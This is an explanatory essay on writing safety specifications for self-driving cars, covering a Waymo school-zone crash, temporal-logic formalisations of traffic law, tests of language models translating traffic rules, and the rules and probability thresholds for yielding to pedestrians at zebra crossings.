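Waymo says its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. It says the car hit her at under 6 mph and estimates that an attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph (a later section examines the model behind that estimate). The NTSB confirms that the car was initially travelling at 17 mph but has published no impact speed. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if Waymo's figures are right, the faster reaction was a real benefit to the girl.

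The obvious objection is that a careful driver might not have been in the same situation, because she would have slowed down before the child appeared. Braking at a steady rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo car's braking would therefore have brought it to a stop from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

So a car approaching at about 16 mph would have stopped just in time if it had braked equally hard and had the same distance to brake.

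On the assumptions below, a human driver would have gained as much from approaching 3 mph slower as from reacting as quickly as the car. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the difference between hitting the girl at 14 mph and at 6 mph corresponds to a delay of only about 0.3 seconds. If the car took half a second to respond, a human who took 0.3 seconds longer but approached at about 14 mph instead of 17 would also have hit her at about 6 mph. A human approaching at just over 13 mph would have stopped before reaching her.

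This calculation simplifies the crash. It relies on Waymo's figures, assumes steady braking and keeps the girl at the same distance from the car. A slower car would have reached the gap later and might have missed her altogether, because she was moving quickly and had nearly cleared the car's path. The calculation also does not show that 16 mph was the right speed to choose beforehand. If she had come out 2 metres closer, the self-driving car would have needed to be travelling at about 13 mph to stop in time.

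The posted limits don't settle the matter either. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph stretch. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably exceeding the lower limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the distances don't prove it. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 7 metres per second squared takes less than 4 metres, which leaves more than 8 metres in which the car could have sped up from 15 to 17 mph. A gentle acceleration of about 0.75 metres per second squared would have been enough. If the car did speed up, one can ask why it did so beside a queue of cars outside a school, even if it obeyed both limits.

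### Where the investigations stand

Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA has published a finding on the cause. The NTSB's account of 3 March is preliminary, and the agency intends to issue safety recommendations when it finishes its investigation. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January that covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The Straits Times mentioned the evaluation on 9 November but reported no outcome. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that some people in Santa Monica called for Waymo's service to be suspended before the investigations were finished.

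NHTSA has asked Waymo for the parts of its specification relevant to this crash. It asked how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits, whether its approach varies by location, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. It also asked how often each car had driven through a school zone or picked up or dropped off passengers in one. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers, so outsiders don't know whether the software is designed to slow down beside a queue of cars at a school.

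## Turning traffic law into rules a machine can check

Governments have written down much of what they expect of drivers, so a developer might hope to take a safety specification straight from the traffic code. Rizaldi and Althoff (2015) argued in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that if a developer can prove that a car always obeys the traffic rules, nobody can hold it responsible for a collision. The argument works only if the rules are formalised as a court would interpret them. Researchers have mostly tested the idea on Germany's road traffic regulations, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO).

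### Always, eventually and until

Many traffic rules concern the order in which things happen. Researchers therefore write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true always, eventually or until something else happens. They build these statements from predicates, which are conditions such as "the car is touching the lane line" that are either true or false at each recorded moment of a drive.

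- "Always", written **G** for "globally", means that a condition is true at every moment from now on. For example, the car is always below the speed limit.
- "Eventually", written **F** for "finally", means that a condition is true now or at some later moment. For example, the car eventually leaves the junction.
- "Until", written **U**, means that one condition stays true up to the moment when another becomes true. For example, the car stays stopped until the light is green.

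Rules of the road mostly use "always", because drivers have to obey them all the time. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) points out that descriptions of hazards mostly use "eventually" and "until", because a hazard develops through a series of events.

When a program checks a recorded drive, the result can depend on exactly how the logic defines "until". In the version Rizaldi uses in his thesis, "until" requires the second condition to come true before the recording ends. If the recording stops while the light is still red, a driver who stayed stopped the whole time has broken the rule "stay stopped until the light is green". An engineer who notices the problem can fix it with a weaker "until" that doesn't require the light to turn green.

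### From a German sentence to a formula

*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) translates part of the StVO's paragraph on overtaking. Under this paragraph, a driver who moves into the left lane to overtake must not endanger anyone following, must return to the right lane "as soon as possible", and must not obstruct the road user she has overtaken.

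The team, which included legal scholars, first worked out what these duties mean. A driver already in the left lane may have to slow down for the overtaking car if she can do so safely. When the overtaking car returns to the right lane, it must not force anyone to brake. It must also leave the driver behind enough room to stop if the overtaking car brakes in an emergency.

In the next step, which they call codification, the researchers turn each legal phrase into a predicate without yet defining it in measurable terms. They divide overtaking at four moments. The car first touches the line between the lanes at $t_1$ and is completely in the left lane at $t_2$. It touches the line again on its way back at $t_3$ and is completely in the right lane at $t_4$.

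| Predicate | When it is true |
|---|---|
| overtaking | from $t_1$ to $t_4$ |
| begin-overtaking | from $t_1$ to $t_2$ |
| merging | at $t_3$ |
| finish-overtaking | from $t_3$ to $t_4$ |
| sd-rear | while the car has a safe distance to the vehicles behind it |
| safe-to-return | while the car has left enough room to move back in |

The three duties then become three formulas:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{begin-overtaking} \rightarrow \text{sd-rear})$$

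$$\mathbf{G}(\text{merging} \leftrightarrow \text{safe-to-return})$$

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{finish-overtaking} \rightarrow \text{sd-rear})$$

The single arrow means "if the first is true, the second must be true", so the first formula requires the car to have a safe distance to the vehicles behind it whenever it is moving out. The double arrow means that both conditions must be true at the same moments. The researchers use it to express "as soon as possible" by requiring the car to start returning exactly when there is enough room.

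### Giving the predicates a meaning

The formulas are short because most of the difficulty is in defining the predicates, which Rizaldi and his co-authors call concretisation. They model the road as lanelets, which are pieces of lane with a left and a right boundary, and each car as a rectangle. A car is in a lane if all four corners of its rectangle lie inside the lanelet and none of its edges crosses a boundary. A program checks this at each recorded moment to find $t_1$ to $t_4$. For the two predicates about distance, it uses a safe-distance formula like the one in RSS, with a response time for the driver behind.

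The researchers proved in Isabelle that the program applies these definitions correctly, and generated the working code from the proof. A car could touch the line and move away again between recorded moments, so Rizaldi enlarges each rectangle to cover everywhere the car could have been between them. The program may then detect the start of overtaking slightly too early, so the duty to the vehicles behind also begins early.

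None of this shows that the definitions match the law. In the 2017 version, a car has overtaken only if it returns to its original lane. If it never does, the program discards the incident and looks for a new one. The program therefore does not count a driver as overtaking if she pulls out and stays in the left lane for the rest of the journey, even though she is the clearest example of someone who did not return as soon as possible. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1968 that passing another vehicle is overtaking whether or not the driver returns.

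### A manoeuvre that fails the formula

Rizaldi's thesis applies the formulas to a manoeuvre from motion-planning software. A car travelling at 60 km/h overtakes one travelling at 40 km/h. The faster car touches the line after 0.8 seconds and again, on its way back, after 7.3 seconds. The manoeuvre satisfies the first and third formulas but fails the second, because at some moments the car has enough room to return but is not returning.

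The thesis gives enough figures to estimate how late the faster car was in returning. Both cars can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the slower driver takes one second to respond. She needs 18.8 metres to stop and the faster car needs 17.4, so a gap of 1.4 metres counts as safe. If she kept her speed, the gap reached that size after about 4.5 seconds, almost three seconds before the faster car began to return.

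But moving back in 1.4 metres ahead of another car would alarm most drivers. The distance is sufficient in the calculation only because the car in front is faster and pulling away. A driver who found it too close would brake, and according to the legal analysis, the overtaking car must not force her to. So the second formula can require something that the law probably forbids.

Another problem is that "merging" is true only at the moment $t_3$, whereas the gap normally stays large enough after that. The double arrow requires both conditions to be true at the same moments, so even a driver with perfect timing would violate the formula a moment later.

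Rizaldi found that the manoeuvre passes if he replaces the double arrow with a single one, so that the car may return only when there is enough room. This removes "as soon as possible" from the rule, and a driver could then stay in the left lane for an hour. A less drastic repair is to set a time limit. Metric temporal logic, an extension that attaches time limits to the operators, allows a rule such as

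$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{in-left-lane} \wedge \text{safe-to-return}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,\text{merging}\big)$$

Whenever the car is in the left lane and has enough room, it must start to return within three seconds. (The symbol $\wedge$ means "and".) On the estimate above, the manoeuvre would pass with a three-second limit but fail with a two-second one. The StVO gives neither number. The new formula also doesn't allow for a driver who stays in the left lane because she is about to pass a second lorry.

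### What human drivers do

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated a larger group of StVO rules for dual carriageways, leaving out those that involve pedestrians or cyclists. They split each rule into a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do. They then searched the StVO for exceptions and added them to the premise.

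The ban on overtaking on the right, for example, has exceptions for lanes that lead off the main road, acceleration and deceleration lanes, built-up areas and dense traffic. The formula uses "until" to describe passing on the right: the car is behind the other one until it is to its right, and stays to its right until it is in front. The StVO gives no figure for "dense" traffic, so the researchers defined it as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

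They then replayed recordings of human drivers at two places where traffic merges, one in Germany and one in China, and counted violations.

| Rule | Unit | Violations in Germany | Violations in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns where a lane ends (zipper merge) | vehicles | about 1% | more than 2% |
| Keep a safe distance to the car behind when changing lanes | lane changes | about 25% | about 25% |
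| Keep a safe distance to the car in front | driving time | about 8% | about 4% |

A few bad drivers can't account for violations in a quarter of lane changes. The rate is high partly because the data come from dense merging traffic, where drivers have to squeeze in before their lane ends. The formula also seems stricter than the law. The StVO forbids endangering the driver behind, and a driver can leave less than the full emergency-braking distance without putting anyone in danger.

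The figures for the distance to the car in front depend heavily on the response time. Esterle and colleagues set it to one second and found many more violations than earlier work that had left it out. The same drivers can therefore look careful or careless depending on a number that the StVO doesn't contain. Their rule also has no exception for a driver who loses her safe distance because someone cuts in, which must happen often where traffic merges.

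Drivers at the Chinese site also broke the rule on overtaking speed much more often than those at the German site. The StVO requires drivers to overtake at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle being overtaken. The researchers took this to mean 10 km/h faster, based on a German court ruling about lorries, and applied it to cars in both countries. The result therefore does not show that the Chinese drivers broke Chinese law.

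Testing a formula on recorded traffic is still useful because it exposes mistakes in the formula. Esterle and colleagues corrected several predicates this way. They note that a violation rate near 100 per cent would probably mean the formula is wrong. A rate of 25 per cent is harder to interpret. They also say lawyers still need to check their legal analysis.

### Motorways and junctions

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues brought lawyers in earlier in the process. They worked in Althoff's group in Munich, where Rizaldi had written his thesis. They first collect the relevant statutes and court decisions, then rewrite each rule in precise ordinary language, which a lawyer can check without being able to read temporal logic. They then define the predicates and write the formula.

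The paper presents nine motorway rules, which the researchers evaluated on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. One of these is the rule on safe distance. The StVO says that drivers must keep such a distance "as a rule", which admits that there are exceptions without listing them. Maierhofer and colleagues wrote one out. In simplified form, their formula is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{same-lane} \wedge \text{in-front} \wedge \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}\,\text{cut-in}) \rightarrow \text{safe-distance}\big)$$

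The operator **O** ("once") refers to the past, and $\neg$ means "not". If another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start to cut in during the last $t_c$ seconds, the car must keep a safe distance from it. After a cut-in, the car has $t_c$ seconds to restore the gap. Without this exception, one driver's cut-in would put another driver in breach of the law, and drivers could avoid that only by leaving a gap large enough for anyone to move into.

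The same group has since turned to junctions. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) distinguish junctions with traffic lights, those with priority signs and those with neither, because different rules apply to each. The group designed its predicates for reuse. A predicate such as "the car is on the main carriageway" does not depend on German law, so another country's rules can use it.

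### A Digital Highway Code

In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) suggest something similar for Britain: a version of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users, that software can read. They begin with two rules about junctions. Rule 170 requires drivers to look out for other road users, give way to pedestrians crossing the road they are turning into, and wait for a safe gap. Rule 171 requires them to stop at a stop sign with a solid white line.

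The researchers draw each rule as a flowchart and then turn it into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. For rule 170, the main states are "away from the junction", "at the junction" and "on the junction". The car can enter the junction only if there is no threat of a collision, no pedestrian ahead and a large enough gap. The clocks allow for the time these checks take. Non-specialists can follow a flowchart more easily than a formula, which helps if traffic lawyers are to review it.

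The proposal is at an early stage, and the researchers have not tested it on traffic data. They leave the size of the safe gap open because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. They also leave out how the car stops at the sign. Their next step is to run the automata for several rules together in a verification program called UPPAAL and look for conflicts. One example is a red light with a green arrow, where one rule forbids a turn that another allows. (How a car should rank conflicting rules is the subject of a later section.)

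A digital version would also have to preserve the difference between "must" and "should". In the Highway Code, "must" indicates a legal requirement. Breaking a "should" rule is not an offence in itself, although a court can take it into account. Temporal logic has no operator for "should". Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, marks different kinds of duty explicitly, but Rizaldi considers it better suited to checking a legal text for contradictions than to monitoring a car. Some rules, such as the ban on using a phone while driving, will hardly be relevant to a machine.

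### Why some rules resist translation

In *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017), Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in artificial intelligence and law, looked in Dutch traffic law for features that have long made law hard for computers to handle, including vague terms, exceptions, conflicting rules, changes in the rules and the need for common sense. He then assessed three approaches to designing a car that obeys the law and asked how far existing computer models of legal argument could help.

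Vague words are the most obvious obstacle. Courts have given some of them a number, such as the 10 km/h for overtaking lorries, and physics helps with others, such as "sufficient distance". Neither approach works for "due care". British law defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, so applying the definition still requires judgement. Passing a school at 40 km/h may be careful at midnight but careless at 8:30 am. A programmer can write rules for both cases, but the next case may depend on something that neither rule mentions.

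Unstated exceptions are harder to find, because nothing in the text points to them. They have to be written down for a program, even though human readers supply them without noticing. If a traffic light is stuck on red, a car that obeys it literally will wait forever. Maierhofer and colleagues' rule against unnecessary braking has a similar gap. It lists the situations in which braking is acceptable and treats all other braking as unnecessary. No German court would punish a driver for braking hard for a deer, but read literally, the list does not cover it, because the exception for an unsafe gap applies only to a vehicle ahead.

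Traffic rules often depend on a driver's intention, which no sensor can measure. German law forbids drivers from holding up traffic "without good reason" by going too slowly, and a court can ask a driver what her reason was. Under another of Maierhofer and colleagues' rules, a car on the motorway must not move into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead on the slip road is about to join. Their formula defines "about to join" as "is on the slip road now and will eventually be on the main carriageway". A program checking a recording can look ahead to find out whether the vehicle joined, but a car on the road has to predict it, which raises the same difficulties as predicting pedestrians. The formula also sets no time limit, so a vehicle that queues on the slip road for a minute before joining counts as "about to join" the whole time.

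Finally, traffic rules vary by place and change over time. Most American states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign allows it. A car's software must apply that ban from the street where the car enters the city. Alves and Schwammberger's summary of rule 170 of the Highway Code gives priority to pedestrians who have started to cross, but a revision in January 2022 added that drivers should also give way to people waiting to cross.

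### Whether vagueness can be removed

A designer can respond to these obstacles by building fixed rules into the car, having it reason about the law while it drives, or training it on examples of lawful driving. Fixed rules are the easiest to check but the most likely to fail in a case nobody thought of. A car that weighs rules and exceptions could handle more cases, but it would have to reason within a fraction of a second, and someone would still have to supply the exceptions. Training avoids writing the rules down, but the car would also learn drivers' bad habits.

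Researchers disagree about why traffic law is vague, and the reason affects how much fixed rules can achieve. Maierhofer and colleagues say that laws are imprecise because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. A self-driving car records the scene around it, so on their view precise rules make sense for it. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues say in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) that drafters use open terms deliberately, so that a rule can adapt to different circumstances. If so, better records will not remove the need for judgement.

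Each explanation is probably right about different rules. A witness can rarely say whether a gap was 20 metres or 25, so the law had little use for an exact figure, but a car that measures the gap can be held to one. "Due care", however, would stay vague even if the court had a perfect recording. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids behaviour that endangers or obstructs traffic. It is useful because it covers behaviour that no other article mentions, so replacing it with a finite list would defeat its purpose.

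### The data behind a legal rule

A program that checks traffic rules needs the law in a form it can use, and the law includes more than statutes. The 10 km/h figure and the definition of overtaking come from court rulings, so a developer who read only the StVO would miss them. Legal commentaries collect such rulings, but in prose, and someone has to update the formulas when a court rules differently.

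The program also needs information about which rules apply at each place. In Britain, local authorities use legal documents called traffic regulation orders to impose speed limits, one-way streets and parking bans. Many of these orders exist mainly as text for human readers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gave the government powers to make authorities provide this information digitally. A car can receive a digital order before it reaches the street, which is particularly useful for temporary restrictions. The authority has to keep the digital order up to date, as with notices of roadworks.

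A car can read traffic signs with its cameras, but dirt, graffiti or a parked lorry can hide a sign, and some signs have conditions. A German speed limit may apply only when the road is wet, so the car must also judge the surface. If the sign and the digital traffic order disagree, the developer has to decide which one the car should follow. The lower speed limit is usually the safer choice, but there is no equivalent safer choice for a one-way street.

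Detailed maps can store some of this information. Lanelet2, an open map framework, can record speed limits, signs, traffic lights, road type, whether the road is in a built-up area, and which lanes have priority. Esterle and colleagues found that it doesn't cover more elaborate rules, such as those on overtaking or the zipper merge. The map can supply only some of the predicates for those rules, and the researchers assumed in their tests that information about special lanes was available.

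The remaining predicates concern other road users, whose positions and speeds the car has to measure. Investigators need these measurements, along with the car's own position and speed, to check a drive afterwards. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore assume a recorder that stores what the car observed about others or received from them by radio. If the sensors missed a motorcycle, the recording will not contain it, and the program may report that the car obeyed every rule.

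### Translation by language models

Translating traffic rules by hand takes both a lawyer and a logician, so researchers have tried using large language models for part of the work. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) used them to translate rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic, with a person involved in the process. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes a system by Cai and colleagues in which a language model instead adjusts a driving program's decisions at motorway slip roads to fit the traffic rules. This system doesn't translate the rules into formulas, so an inspector has no fixed rule to examine.

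Zin and colleagues tested whether a model can produce correct rules without human help. They took 20 rules from German court decisions about one road marking, the solid white line, and asked GPT-4.1 to translate them into Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from facts and rules. They tried three methods and checked every result by hand.

| Method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
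| Rewrite the rule in simplified, formal English first, then translate | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Translate the ordinary legal sentence directly | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Guide the model through four stages | 15 of 20 (75%) |

In the four-stage method, the model first identifies who must do what and under which conditions. It then describes the scene, including details that the rule leaves out, such as a solid line separating opposing lanes. Next, it writes the code, and finally an explanation that a person can check. The other two methods gave the model 19 worked examples instead.

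The four-stage method got three more rules right than direct translation, but with only 20 rules, that difference could easily be due to chance. It also failed on two rules that another method got right. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. But a developer could not use a set of rules in which one in four is wrong, and would not know in advance which ones were wrong.

Some of the errors would be easy to overlook. One rule concerns lanes marked for traffic going straight or turning left, and direct translation changed the "or" to "and". Another rule forbids drivers from starting to overtake if the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line, and all three methods failed to connect the narrow lane with the ban. When the researchers' rules said "safe distance", the model often created a predicate with that name but no number, which is faithful to the law but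 does not tell the program how to calculate the distance.

Prolog caused some of the trouble because it has no built-in operators for time. Given a rule like "stop until the light turns green", the model tended to write a permanent ban. It captured many exceptions that begin with "unless", but did not consistently state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Zin and colleagues conclude that people still have to check the results.

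All three methods failed on the only rule about a pedestrian. Under this rule, someone crossing a road with a solid white line between the lanes may trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. The rule only states what one road user may assume about another, and doesn't require or forbid anything.

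## Yielding to pedestrians

On the example street, a safe car gives way to anyone who is on the zebra crossing or about to use it. Traffic laws contain versions of this rule, but lawmakers disagree about when the driver's duty begins, and a self-driving car's computer needs that point specified.

### Three crossing laws

The table compares section 21950 of the California Vehicle Code, section 26 of Germany's StVO (pedestrians' duties are in section 25), and Britain's Highway Code. In the Highway Code, the driver's duty is in the *Introduction* and the pedestrian's is in *Rules for pedestrians (1 to 35)*.

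| Place | When the driver has to yield | What the pedestrian owes |
|---|---|---|
| California | When she is crossing within a crosswalk | Not to step suddenly into the path of a very close vehicle, and not to delay traffic needlessly |
| Germany | When she recognisably wants to use the crossing | To cross briskly by the shortest way, paying attention to traffic |
| Britain | By law, once she has moved onto the crossing; as advice, while she waits | To wait until traffic has stopped or the road is clear, and not to loiter on the crossing |

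California's duty to yield, read literally, doesn't cover someone waiting on the kerb. A person who has put one foot on the road and stopped to look is harder to classify, because she is within the crosswalk but may not be "crossing" it. She is probably covered by another part of the same section of the law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian within a crosswalk to take all due care and slow down as far as the pedestrian's safety requires, whether or not the pedestrian is moving.

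German law requires drivers to act earlier than California's does. They must approach at moderate speed and, if necessary, wait for someone still on the pavement who "recognisably" wants to cross. The test is what a driver could see, so nobody has to prove what the pedestrian intended. But a self-driving car still has to interpret the pedestrian's behaviour, whereas under California's wording it could mostly rely on her position.

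In Britain, a driver's legal duty to give way at a zebra crossing begins when a pedestrian steps onto it, but the Highway Code advises pedestrians not to step onto it until the traffic has stopped. If both did only that, the pedestrian would have to wait until the road was empty. Pedestrians can cross sooner because drivers also "should" give way to people who are waiting. The Hong Kong Transport Department addresses the same problem by advising pedestrians to put "a small step" on the crossing, if necessary, to show drivers that they want to cross.

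Away from crossings, pedestrians usually have to yield to vehicles. In California, a pedestrian outside a crosswalk must yield to traffic that is close enough to be a hazard, though drivers must still take care, according to the City of San Ramon's summary of state rules. Under the California Vehicle Code, drivers also keep their duty of care when a pedestrian makes a mistake at a crosswalk. Since 2023, police in the state can stop a pedestrian for breaking the crosswalk rules only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision.

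### What RSS requires at a crossing

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a pedestrian waiting at a red light like someone on the pavement of a road where cars have priority. A car approaching on green may drive at normal speed, but it has to brake if she steps out while it is still a safe distance away. If she steps out when the car is closer than that and it hits her, the car is not responsible, provided it did what it could to avoid her.

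Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the safe distance at 50 km/h is 23 metres on a dry road and 35 on a wet one. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car is responsible for hitting her on the dry road but not on the wet one. She has no way of knowing the safe distance. If she steps out 25 metres ahead on the wet road, a car that begins braking after half a second hits her at about 25 km/h. From 40 km/h, it would have stopped 4 metres short of her. RSS doesn't require the car to slow down for a restless teenager at the kerb, as many drivers would.

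On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing against the signal. Two cars had set off on green, one with a human driver and the other a self-driving car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi unit. The pedestrian had already crossed the Cruise car's lane when the human-driven car hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. RSS checks each pair of road users separately, so it gives a car little reason to slow down for a pedestrian who has left its path and is standing in the next lane. California's duty of care is broader because it covers any pedestrian in the crosswalk whom a driver is approaching.

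RSS also doesn't require cars to yield in the ordinary sense. A car that passes a metre away from a standing pedestrian stays outside the 50-centimetre radius around her, so it satisfies the safe-distance rule even if she has been waiting at the zebra crossing for a minute. The specification for the example street therefore needs a separate rule requiring cars to let people cross.

On ordinary residential streets, by contrast, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give pedestrians priority over cars in RSS, even where the law does not. In California, for example, a person crossing between junctions normally has to yield.

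### The rule as a formula

In temporal logic, the rule for the example street could be

$$\mathbf{G}\big(((\text{on-zebra} \vee \text{wants-to-cross}) \wedge \text{can-stop}) \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{enter-zebra}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{finished})\big)$$

The symbol $\vee$ means "or", and **W** is the weaker "until" from the previous section. If a pedestrian is on the zebra crossing or wants to cross, and the car can still stop, the car must stay off the crossing until the pedestrian has finished.

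The condition "can-stop" is necessary because no rule can make a car stop within 5 metres from 50 km/h. It also creates a loophole, since a car that arrives too fast has no duty to yield. A second formula, based on the German requirement of moderate speed, closes most of it:

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{approaching-zebra} \wedge \text{person-near}) \rightarrow \text{moderate-speed}\big)$$

German law gives no figure for "moderate". At 30 km/h, a car with a response time of half a second can stop within about 9 metres on a dry road and 13 on a wet one. On ice it needs 39, so the permitted speed has to depend on the road surface.

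### Testing the predicates

Even the predicate "on-zebra" needs careful definition. A pram reaches the road about a metre before the parent pushing it, so a program that checks only the parent's feet will react late. Britain treats a zebra with a central island as two crossings, so someone on the far half is not yet on the half in front of the car. In Germany, the predicate also depends on how a person is moving. *Verhalten an Fußgängerüberwegen*, a leaflet from the Bremen police station Polizeirevier Horn, says that cyclists, including children, have priority only if they dismount. The car therefore has to distinguish someone riding a bicycle from someone pushing one, but the specification should not let it assert its priority over a child who is riding.

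Two people chatting at the kerb are the classic hard case for "wants-to-cross", because they are standing where people wait but facing each other. If the car stops for them and they keep talking, "finished" never becomes true, and the formula makes the car wait indefinitely. A time limit solves this, for example by letting the car go if nobody moves within three seconds of it stopping. But an older woman who follows the British advice will first make sure that the traffic has stopped, and may need longer than three seconds to do that and set off. The car should therefore move away slowly at first and stop again if anyone moves towards the road.

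When a pedestrian waves a self-driving car on, it is safer for the car to treat the wave as evidence that she will stay where she is, and to pull away gently, than to assume she has given up her priority. German law lets road users give up their priority, but others may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with them. Human drivers do this with a nod, which a self-driving car can't give, and the car may have misread a wave to a friend across the street. The car should not wave people across either. British drivers are instructed not to invite pedestrians to cross, because another vehicle may be coming, and the same objection applies to a display on the car that tells people to walk.

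When an adult is holding a child's hand, the adult normally decides when they cross, so "wants-to-cross" should apply to the pair. The limits on movement should still apply to each separately, because the child may pull free. The Highway Code advises adults to hold children's hands firmly and to stay between them and the traffic. A camera can show whether the adult is between the child and the traffic, but gives little idea of how firm the grip is.

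If someone crosses 10 metres away from the zebra, both predicates are false and the formula requires nothing of the car. The car still has its other duties, including keeping a safe distance and evading. People often cut a corner and walk a metre outside the stripes, and ignoring them is harder to justify. If the car's estimate of a pedestrian's position is wrong by 30 centimetres, "on-zebra" could also switch on and off as she walks along the edge. Extending the zebra by 2 metres on each side in the software would prevent most of these problems.

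Finally, the specification has to define when a pedestrian has finished crossing. If the road is 7 metres wide and she walks at 1.4 metres per second, starting from the car's side, she leaves the car's lane after 2.5 seconds and reaches the far pavement after 5. Some American states require drivers to yield only while a pedestrian is on the driver's half of the road or close to it. California's statute has no such limit. Waiting until she reaches the pavement delays the car by another 2.5 seconds, but protects her if she drops something and turns back.

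### How likely must a crossing be?

A prediction program doesn't output "wants to cross". It gives a probability, and the developer has to decide how high that probability must be before the car stops. The answer depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Suppose that failing to yield is 20 times as bad as stopping needlessly. If $p$ is the probability that she will cross, driving on has an expected cost of $20p$ and stopping has an expected cost of $1-p$. The car should stop when

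$$20p > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

For any other ratio $r$, the threshold is $1/(1+r)$. To see the effect of this choice, suppose a car encounters 1,000 people near the zebra. Of these, 900 are walking past and each have a 2 per cent chance of crossing, 60 are hard to interpret and have a 30 per cent chance, and 40 are clearly waiting and have a 95 per cent chance. On average, 74 of the 1,000 will want to cross.

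| How much worse failing to yield is | Threshold | Stops | Needless stops | Failures to yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 40 | 2 | 36 |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 100 | 44 | 18 |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 1,000 | 926 | 0 |

With a ratio of 20, the car still fails to yield to 18 people who want to cross, all of whom looked like passers-by. To avoid those failures, it would have to stop for everybody near the crossing, adding 49 needless stops for each failure prevented. Better prediction would improve this trade-off, because some of the 18 probably gave signs that the program missed.

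The calculation works only if the probabilities are accurate. If the program estimates a 4 per cent chance of crossing for people who cross 8 per cent of the time, the car will drive past them when it should stop.

It also leaves out the option of slowing down. Covering the last 50 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes about 2.4 seconds longer, and on a dry road the car can then wait to decide until it is about 9 metres away. By then, most people have made it clear whether they will cross. Slowing down is usually better than choosing early between a full stop and driving on.

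### Who may set the ratio

Developers currently set this ratio, sometimes without writing it down. When a team tunes its software until rides feel smooth, it also decides how often the car will fail to yield. The company has an incentive to set the ratio low because it is paid by the passengers whom needless stops annoy, not by the pedestrians the car fails to yield to.

Regulators would be a more natural choice to set the ratio, as with the values in RSS. In Britain, it could go in the statement of safety principles that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish after consulting groups that represent the industry, road users and road safety. An official ratio would be awkward to defend in public, since publishing it would mean admitting that the car will sometimes drive past people who want to cross. But any car that acts on probabilities has such a ratio, even if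 nobody publishes it.

A regulator could also set a standard for results and leave the ratio to the manufacturer. For example, it could require cars to yield to 95 per cent of people who want to use a zebra. Testers could check that without access to the software. In the table, the car with a ratio of 20 yields to 56 of 74 people, or 76 per cent, so it would fail. The regulator would also need to limit needless stops, because otherwise a manufacturer could pass with a car that stopped at every zebra.

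Failures to yield also vary widely in severity. Usually, a pedestrian waits a few more seconds for the next gap, but occasionally she has already stepped out and has to jump back. A single ratio treats these as equally bad, so a specification should penalize the second much more heavily.

### Yielding as a social exchange

The chance that the pedestrian crosses depends partly on what the car does, but the calculation treats it as fixed. She is more likely to step out if the car slows down. If it keeps its speed, she will probably wait, and the software may then record that it correctly predicted she wouldn't cross. A developer who measures accuracy this way could end up with a car that never yields but whose predictions are nearly always counted as correct.

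Human drivers often fail to yield to pedestrians at crosswalks. For *Estimated Car Cost as a Predictor of Driver Yielding Behaviors for Pedestrians*, Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues (2020) had people cross at marked crosswalks in Las Vegas. Of 461 cars, 28 per cent yielded, and drivers of more expensive cars yielded less often. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) reported that at a crosswalk in Portland, Oregon, twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians as white ones before somebody stopped, and that Black pedestrians waited about a third longer. The study used only six pedestrians at that one crosswalk, but its results are a good reason not to train a car simply to copy human drivers.

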